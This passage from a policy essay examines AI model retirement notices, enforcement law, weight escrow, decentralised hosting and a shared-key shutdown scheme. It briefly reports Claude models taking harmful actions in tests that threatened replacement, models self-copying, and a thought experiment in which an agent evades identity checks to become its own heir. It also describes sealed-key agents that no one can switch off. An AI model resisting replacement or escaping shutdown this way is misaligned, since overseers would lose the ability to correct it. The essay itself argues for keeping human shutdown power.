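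OpenAI's list includes notices that appear to break the six-month promise. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions on 14 January 2027, three months later. The list gives no safety or compliance reason. A copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* from August 2026 already contained the six-month minimum. On 30 October a developer complained in a thread title on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". The models don't resemble the chat, coding and research variants that the page gives as examples of specialised models, though OpenAI may classify them in a way the page doesn't explain.

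The January shutdown includes three of the four dated snapshots whose configuration labels Ristea and Mavroudis recorded in spring 2026. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat their measurements on those three snapshots through the standard API.

ChatGPT users have had less notice than developers. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying users after complaints, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, assured them of ample notice before any later retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

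In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed an "earliest" shutdown date for each stable model, about a year after its release, and stated that a shutdown would turn the model off completely. By autumn 2026, Google was instead redirecting requests for several retired models to newer ones. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on 13 August, with an introductory price that was supposed to last until the end of the year. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, Google announced in its release notes that it had deprecated the model and that requests for it now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

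On 18 September Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models "are not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice. But on 2 November it deprecated two of them, according to the copies of its notes in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Since 1 December, requests for gemini-2.5-pro have gone to gemini-3.8-flash, which handles some settings differently. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October and will redirect requests for it on 15 December, after giving two weeks' notice.

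Redirecting requests to another model under a dated public notice isn't a silent update, but customers who miss the notice get no error to prompt them to retest. DeepSeek's abandoned plan for V4 Pro had the same weakness.

Google Cloud has a separate policy for Gemini models, so a business that needs one to remain available has reason to check which Google service it is buying from. Google Cloud's *Model versions* explains that a stable model usually has a retirement date from the day of its release, and that new customers lose access a month before that date. Google Cloud can also postpone a retirement. In September 2026, its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced that an image model due to retire in October 2026 would stay available until March 2027.

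| | Anthropic API | OpenAI API | Google Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice for stable models | 60 days | 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants | None stated in the release notes |
| Earliest retirement date | Usually a year after release, "tentative" | None until OpenAI announces a shutdown | About a year after release, on the December 2025 list |
| Stated exceptions | None for safety; partner clouds set their own dates | Safety and compliance | None stated in the release notes |
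| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail on the standard API | Fail for some models, go to a newer model for others |
| A short notice in 2026 | 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 months for GPT-4o | Same day for Gemini 3.7 Flash |

The policy pages from Anthropic and OpenAI name no remedy for a broken promise, such as a refund or an extension. A customer would have to show that the promise forms part of its contract. Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations* refers to a section of the company's terms of service on discontinuing services, but said in 2025 that the policy covers only the products listed there. A hospital or bank that depends on one model would do better to negotiate a notice period, and a penalty for breaking it, before signing.

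### Keeping the weights and keeping the service

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so retirement need not be permanent. The promise also covers models put to significant internal use from then on. Anthropic gave four reasons for caution about retiring models. Some users value particular models, researchers need old models for comparison, and some Claude models had taken harmful actions in fictional tests that threatened them with replacement. The fourth and most speculative reason was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

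Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and to preserve the transcripts with the weights, but it did not commit to acting on the answers.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, making it the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. Paying users can still choose it in Anthropic's chat app, and developers can request API access, which the company intends to grant freely. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic chose to keep this model available partly because many users and researchers were attached to it. The company also gave the model a newsletter for essays in response to its interview answers. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models.

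Storing weights is much cheaper than running a service. The largest Llama model mentioned earlier takes up 2.3 terabytes, which would cost about $46 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. To answer requests, a company also has to reserve expensive chips and maintain the serving software and filters. Anthropic estimates that the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves, and gives this as its reason for retiring models.

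Keeping a model's weights also doesn't preserve the rest of its deployed configuration. If Anthropic restored a model in 2030 with new filters, a new system prompt and different serving software, the model's answers could differ from those researchers recorded in 2026. The commitment mentions weights, interviews and reports, but not prompts, filters or software, which an archive meant for checking old results would also need.

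Outsiders can't currently confirm that Anthropic still has the weights or that they are unaltered. Publishing a hash of each model's files at retirement would help show that the weights are unaltered, but not that Anthropic still has them. A promise that lasts for the company's lifetime also gives no protection if the company closes.

### Who could enforce the rules

Some breaches are easier to detect than others. If a company retires a model early, requests fail and customers can compare the date with the one announced. If it weakens a filter without updating its safety report, statistical tests may detect a change in refusals, but they can't show which component caused the change or whether the company's framework allowed it.

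Employees are more likely than outsiders to know about an undisclosed change. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish employees for reporting a violation to California's Attorney General, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or handling the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the router might notice an undisclosed change but fall outside that group, although California's general whistleblower law would still apply.

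Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so a customer who discovers a missing report can complain but can't bring the case. The penalties apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that brings in $500 million. Employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees if they win.

The EU's penalties are much larger. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, evaluate the model and order the provider to withdraw it. Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its provider. The Commission could use its powers to uncover a change that outsiders can't see, if officials have some reason to look.

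A public log with independent witnesses would provide a record of when a company changed a deployed system, and would make the evidence harder to dispute. Suppose a company's safety report describes a biology filter, and in June a researcher finds that the service has stopped blocking certain requests. The company replies that it changed the filter in June and is still within the 30 days it has to publish a revised framework. If the log shows that the filter's hash changed on 10 April, the Attorney General can prove that the company is wrong about the date. Without the log, the main evidence is likely to be internal records that the company controls.

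The log would also support SB 53's rule on redactions, which lets developers black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish but requires them to keep the full text for five years. If a company logged a cryptographic commitment to the full text on the day of publication, the Attorney General could later check whether the company had altered the text it handed over.

An unlogged change would still be hard to prove. But if the company also signed the daily statements described earlier, a false statement about catastrophic risk might itself violate SB 53. Neither California nor the EU requires such a log. Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger calls for "logged disclosure", but a company could satisfy that with an ordinary web page unless the rule also required a record the company can't rewrite.

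## Hosting a model so that no single party can switch it off

If a company withdraws a model early, its customers lose the model even if a law penalises the company and a log records when it happened. The model stays available only if someone other than the operator can run it. A service is *censorship-resistant* if no single company, court or government can remove it. Several arrangements come closer to this than ordinary hosting does, but the most resistant ones also make it hard to stop a model that is doing harm.

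### What a running service depends on

| What the service needs | Who can cut it off | What reduces the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | The developer, or whoever holds the only copies | Copies held by other parties |
| Computing power | The owner of the machines or the building | Machines with other owners |
| Network access | Internet providers, domain registrars, app stores | Several addresses and providers |
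| Payment | Banks, card companies, issuers of digital currencies | Several sources of money, or payment in advance |
| Keys | Whoever can sign software, log in to the servers or move the money | Keys split among several people |

A model with secret weights also needs its developer's permission, because other hosts can't lawfully run it without a licence.

A single party may also be able to shut down a model by cutting off payment for its servers. Some AI services accept stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of the dollar, which let customers pay without a bank. But Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that the issuers Circle and Tether can freeze tokens and do so in response to sanctions requests. Stablecoins move on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement so that none can rewrite it alone. Algithami (2026), in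 *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, explains that whoever holds a private key on a blockchain controls the assets attached to it. Keeping several copies of a model's weights therefore gives little protection if one person holds the key to the account that pays for all the servers.

### Contracts with several hosts

In the simplest arrangement, the developer licenses the model to several cloud companies, and each promises to offer it for a fixed period. If one drops the model, customers can move to another, though they should retest it there.

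Suppose there are five hosts, each with a 0.2 probability of dropping the model in a given year, and their decisions are independent. The probability that all five drop it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about one in 3,000. Now add a 5% chance of a single order that binds all five. Customers lose the model if the order comes, or if it doesn't come and every host drops the model for its own reasons:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.0503

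The risk is now about 5%, nearly 160 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the order. Using ten hosts instead of five would still leave it at 5%. Moving two of the five hosts beyond the order's reach would reduce it to about 0.23%. If the order came, the model would then be lost only if those two hosts both dropped it as well, which has a probability of 0.04.

Hosting a model abroad may not protect it from a US order. The order behind Anthropic's June 2026 suspension covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A host abroad that relied on Anthropic's licence would therefore have lost the models too.

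### Escrow of the weights

In software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who gives it to customers if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. An AI developer could deposit a model's weights, system prompt, filters and serving software in the same way. The deposit could outlast the company, unlike Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights.

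The release conditions should be facts the agent can check, such as insolvency or an API that has returned errors for 30 days with no retirement notice in the public log. A condition such as "the developer has made the model worse" would lead to a long dispute. The agent should also run the deposited model once and compare its files with the logged hashes. Otherwise customers might not discover a missing file until after the company has closed.

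An escrow agent could leak the weights or obey an order not to release them. To reduce both risks, the developer can encrypt the deposit and split the decryption key among five custodians, any three of whom can rebuild the key. Two dishonest custodians then can't leak the model, and the other three can still release it if two are lost. Blockchain users protect their funds with similar schemes, which Algithami describes as a way to avoid relying on one key that a thief could steal.

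Escrow protects better against bankruptcy than against a government ban, which would probably bind the custodians and the new hosts as well. Escrow also leaves a gap in service while someone finds enough chips and installs the software. To keep safeguards in place, the contract could allow the model to be released only to named hosts that agree to run the filters deposited with it.

### Published weights

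If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can host the model without waiting for a release condition to be met, and nobody can recall all the copies. Allen and colleagues note that 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips can serve DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. A university or a medium-sized company could therefore keep even a very large model running.

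Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will host the model. An old model may attract too few users to cover the cost of the chips it runs on. Publishing the weights also doesn't preserve any secret prompts and filters used with the model.

A user who runs a published model at home has strong protection against silent changes, because nobody else can alter the files. Running a model privately also makes misuse hard to find. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), decentralised networks at least have an identity that outsiders can monitor, while models on home machines have no shared monitoring system.

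### Decentralised inference networks

Most people don't own a machine large enough to run a big model. A decentralised inference network lets them pool their machines over the internet. Each machine runs a complete small model, or holds some of a large model's layers and passes its results to the next machine.

Passing results between machines in different homes or cities is slow. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a system called BloomBee on one data-centre chip in California and two consumer graphics cards in New Jersey and Canada. It ran a Llama model with 30 billion parameters at 108 tokens a second across 32 simultaneous requests, or about 3.4 tokens a second for each request, which is slower than most people read. An earlier system, Petals, produced 89 tokens a second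 in total.

In another test, Chen and colleagues ran Petals on machines in three US states. Sending data between sites took 57% of the running time, compared with 18% inside a data centre. They therefore recommend such networks for work that can wait, such as processing large sets of documents. They also ran a 65-billion-parameter model, but on machines in one cluster with artificially slowed connections.

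*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) reports a similar limit. When every token had to cross machines in three regions, a conventional design produced only 2.80 to 2.86 tokens a second. BlockTrain avoids most of this delay by producing a whole passage in one trip through the network. It reached 335 tokens a second with 10 billion parameters, but only 4.45 with 75.8 billion. These tests used random weights, so they measured speed, not answer quality. BlockTrain also needs a model trained for its method, so it couldn't keep an existing chatbot running.

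Small models avoid the problem because they fit on one machine. In tests of *PolyLink* (2025) in Hong Kong, single home graphics cards ran a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters at 120 tokens a second and one with 7 billion at 87, and no requests failed. On this evidence, volunteers could keep a small model running at a comfortable speed, or a medium-sized one for overnight jobs. None of these tests involved a trained model close to the size of DeepSeek-R1.

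Home machines also go offline. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, calculate that if three copies of a model were each available 90% of the time and failed independently, at least one would be available 99.9% of the time. They warn that real failures are correlated and want networks to publish measured results instead. Splitting a model across machines makes it less reliable. If four machines each hold a quarter of the layers and are each available 90% of the time, all four are available together only 66% of the time. Three copies of every quarter would raise this to 99.6%, but would take twelve machines.

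A host who earns money for each answer has a reason to substitute a cheaper model. A decentralised network can therefore keep a service available while making silent substitution more likely. Lin and Zhang propose holding back a host's earnings for seven days and confiscating them if a random audit finds cheating. Let *p* be the chance that an answer gets audited, *d* the chance that an audit catches a cheat, and *E* the earnings held back. Cheating doesn't pay if

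*p* × *d* × *E* ≥ the gain from cheating on one answer

A host that answers 2,000 requests a day has 14,000 payments at risk after a week. If an audit has a 90% chance of detecting cheating on the answer it checks, and cheating on an answer saves no more than the payment for it, auditing one answer in 12,600 is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

The scheme fails if audits wrongly flag too many honest hosts. If hosts will tolerate losing 1% of their income to false accusations, the audit can wrongly flag at most 0.9% of honest answers. Several of the statistical tests described earlier have a false alarm rate of about 5%, which is too high. Regenerating the answer on matching hardware is more promising.

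### Who controls a decentralised network

A network can have thousands of machines and still depend on a few people. Lin and Zhang identify owning the computers, recording the history, judging the work and releasing the payments as four separate powers that an operator may keep. They describe BeeNet, a live network, as an early case in which outsiders can supply computers but the operator still runs the audits. In October 2026 they sent it 32 requests, and all succeeded. Every answer carried the same hardware label, so the test could not show how well independently owned machines perform.

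Bittensor was the largest decentralised AI project by market value in 2025, according to *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025). Participants stake its digital currency, TAO, by locking it up in return for influence over rewards. Lui and Sun studied all 64 of its subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake. One person can own several wallets, so even fewer people may have been in control.

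These figures may be out of date because the data end in February 2025, a day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets. Lui and Sun also work for FLock.io, another company in the field.

A dispute in April 2026 raised the same question about Bittensor's upgrades. Covenant AI, which had trained a 72-billion-parameter model on the network, announced that it was leaving. Three people manage the keys for network upgrades, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled all three keys and had suspended payments to Covenant's subnets. Steeves replied that he has no power to suspend such payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Even if Steeves is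 right, three keyholders are few for a network that is supposed to be controlled by nobody. Bittensor's token, TAO, lost 15% of its value within two hours of the announcement, which also reduced the value of hosts' earnings.

### Agents with sealed keys

The most extreme arrangement is meant to remove all human control. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, keeps its keys in a trusted execution environment, so even the person who launched the agent can't read them or sign in its place. A *smart contract*, a program that a blockchain runs exactly as written, controls the agent's money, and the agent pays for its own computing.

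Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, observe that an agent hosted this way can go bankrupt but doesn't die, since anyone can revive it by adding money to its wallet. Their example is Spore.fun, an experiment launched in 2024 with agents that hold their own wallets and social media accounts. According to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), no human can step in and stop the agents.

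*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a fully independent agent by four properties: it works without supervision, earns what it spends, can continue elsewhere if one host shuts it down, and adapts when conditions change. An agent with only the first property stops when its sponsor stops paying, and one that also earns its own money still stops if its host turns off the machine.

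In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that no agent yet had all four properties, partly because models made too many mistakes on long tasks. Models have improved at long tasks since then, so this obstacle is shrinking. In August, Allen and colleagues reported that models could copy themselves on one machine but could not yet complete the whole process on outside infrastructure, where they had particular difficulty with identity checks.

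Such agents can still be stopped, even though they are called "unstoppable". Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet does not free an agent from human control, because operators can still shut down the servers and models the agent uses. Hu and Fangting expect control to shift to the services around the agent, such as websites that can delist it, stablecoin issuers that can freeze its money, and suppliers of outside data that can refuse to serve it. The hardware attacks of 2025 also showed that someone with physical access to a machine may be able to extract its sealed keys.

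Sealed keys are also a poor way to preserve a particular model. If an agent buys its answers from an outside provider, the provider can retire or replace the model. The agent would keep running with the same money and rules, but its users would get a different model.

### Why somebody has to be able to stop a model

A safeguard that blocks a wrongful shutdown can also block a necessary one. OpenAI ended GPT-4o's excessive flattery by restoring an older version, and xAI stopped Grok's antisemitic posts by disabling the bot. If either company had needed the consent of hosts in five countries, the harm would have lasted longer. Delay would be far more dangerous with a model that can find and exploit software flaws.

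The usual remedies, such as a platform suspending the agent or reversing a fraudulent payment, also fail when an agent has no operator. Allen and colleagues point out that an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done damage, that blockchain payments are final, and that investigators may find no known person behind the agent. They suggest building in limits beforehand, such as spending caps and an automatic cut-off when spending suddenly rises. They leave open how anyone could reliably detect and stop an agent that lacked such limits.

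The risk may grow as the agent ages. Hu and Fangting call an agent "feral", like a domestic animal that has gone wild, when its owner has died or lost the keys. Nobody monitors or corrects such an agent any more, but markets still reward whatever behaviour earns it money. It could cause great harm without malfunctioning, just as free-ranging cats kill at least 1.3 billion birds a year in the United States by hunting well.

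Hu and Fangting then try to fix the problem in a thought experiment. They write a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir, and look for ways to defeat it. Attackers forge a death certificate to steal someone's agents. In the final round, an agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf and becomes its own heir. The story is speculation, but any rule that requires a human owner depends on reliably checking that the owner exists. Keeping a responsible person attached to an agent from the start is much easier.

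Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. An employer could comply by disconnecting the model from its own hiring process, even if other hosts kept offering it, but couldn't comply if it needed votes from outsiders to stop its own system. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to fully shut down the copies they controlled.

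Liability is harder to assign when nobody is in charge. Qu and colleagues suggest that courts could freeze or seize an agent's funds, while the people who launched it or profited from it remain liable. They warn that treating the agent as a legal person could let those people escape responsibility. Freezing the funds would also eventually stop the agent, because it could no longer pay for computing.

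There are good reasons to spread control over shutdown among several parties, but they don't justify removing it. A government could use an off switch to silence a model it dislikes, and a company could use one to leave a hospital without a tool its staff rely on. Qu and colleagues also argue that central control can make independent agents rarer but can't prevent them entirely. However, a mistaken shutdown is usually reversible, as when Fable 5 returned after 19 days, while the release of a working cyberattack is not. A hospital can also protect itself with a second model and a tested fallback plan, which is safer for everyone than a model that nobody can correct.

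People need to be able to correct a capable model. This rules out sealed-key agents with no stop function and is a strong reason not to publish the weights of the most dangerous models. Contracts with several hosts and conditional escrow can keep a model available while still allowing it to be stopped.

### Shutdown with several keyholders

A middle course would keep shutdown possible but prevent any one party from ordering it permanently. It could work as follows:

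1. Nine people hold one key each. The operator, the hosts, the customers and independent safety organisations appoint two each, and a court or regulator appoints the ninth.
2. Anyone who wants to retire the service publishes a notice in the transparency log, with the reason and the proposed date.
3. After the notice period, say 90 days, the servers accept the shutdown command only if at least five keyholders have signed it.
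4. In an emergency, the operator can suspend the service immediately for up to 72 hours. It logs the suspension within a few hours, but can hold back details that would help an attacker.
5. The keyholders review the suspension and publish their decision. They need five signatures to extend it.

Under this 5-of-9 rule, four keyholders can't shut down the service by themselves, and five can block a shutdown by refusing to sign. Requiring seven signatures would make a wrongful shutdown harder, but it would also let three keyholders keep a harmful model running.

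The keys control what the software accepts, but a host can still unplug its own machines. The scheme therefore needs several hosts and an escrow deposit from which a replacement can start. Each host should be free to leave, since nobody should have to run a model they consider dangerous.

A government can't compel five signatures if no more than four keyholders live in its territory, but it can still order the operator and the hosts there to stop. They should obey, using the emergency route if necessary, and the rules should allow legally required suspensions to last longer than 72 hours. Hosts elsewhere could continue only if the order didn't bind them, directly or through the developer's licence. The scheme would probably not keep the model available under an order as broad as the one in June 2026. It would produce a prompt review and a dated record of who ordered the suspension, both of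 which could help the operator challenge the order in court.

If one party bribes or pressures five keyholders, enough for a majority, it can retire a useful model or keep a harmful one running. The allegations about Bittensor illustrate why the keyholders' independence matters more than their number. Separate appointments, fixed terms and published votes would make capture harder to carry out and easier to notice. If a captured majority retires a model, customers have 90 days to move or go to court. A court or regulator needs the power to overrule a majority that refuses to stop a harmful model, because waiting would add to the damage.

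Suppose that at three in the morning the operator finds a flaw that exposes customers' conversations. If each keyholder independently has an 80% chance of answering within an hour, at least five will answer 98% of the time. If the chance at night is only 50%, the operator will reach at least five half the time. It therefore has to be able to suspend the service first and seek the keyholders' approval afterwards. The emergency route could also let it restore an approved configuration or install a logged repair to the serving software. It shouldn't let the operator replace the weights, because the operator could then use an emergency as a pretext for switching models.

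The rules also have to cover what happens if too few keyholders respond within 72 hours. An ordinary chatbot should restart, because otherwise the operator could make any emergency shutdown permanent. A model that can carry out serious cyberattacks should stay off until five keyholders agree to restore it. This gives the operator close to sole power to shut down its most dangerous models, but the alternative is to let them restart just because too few keyholders responded.
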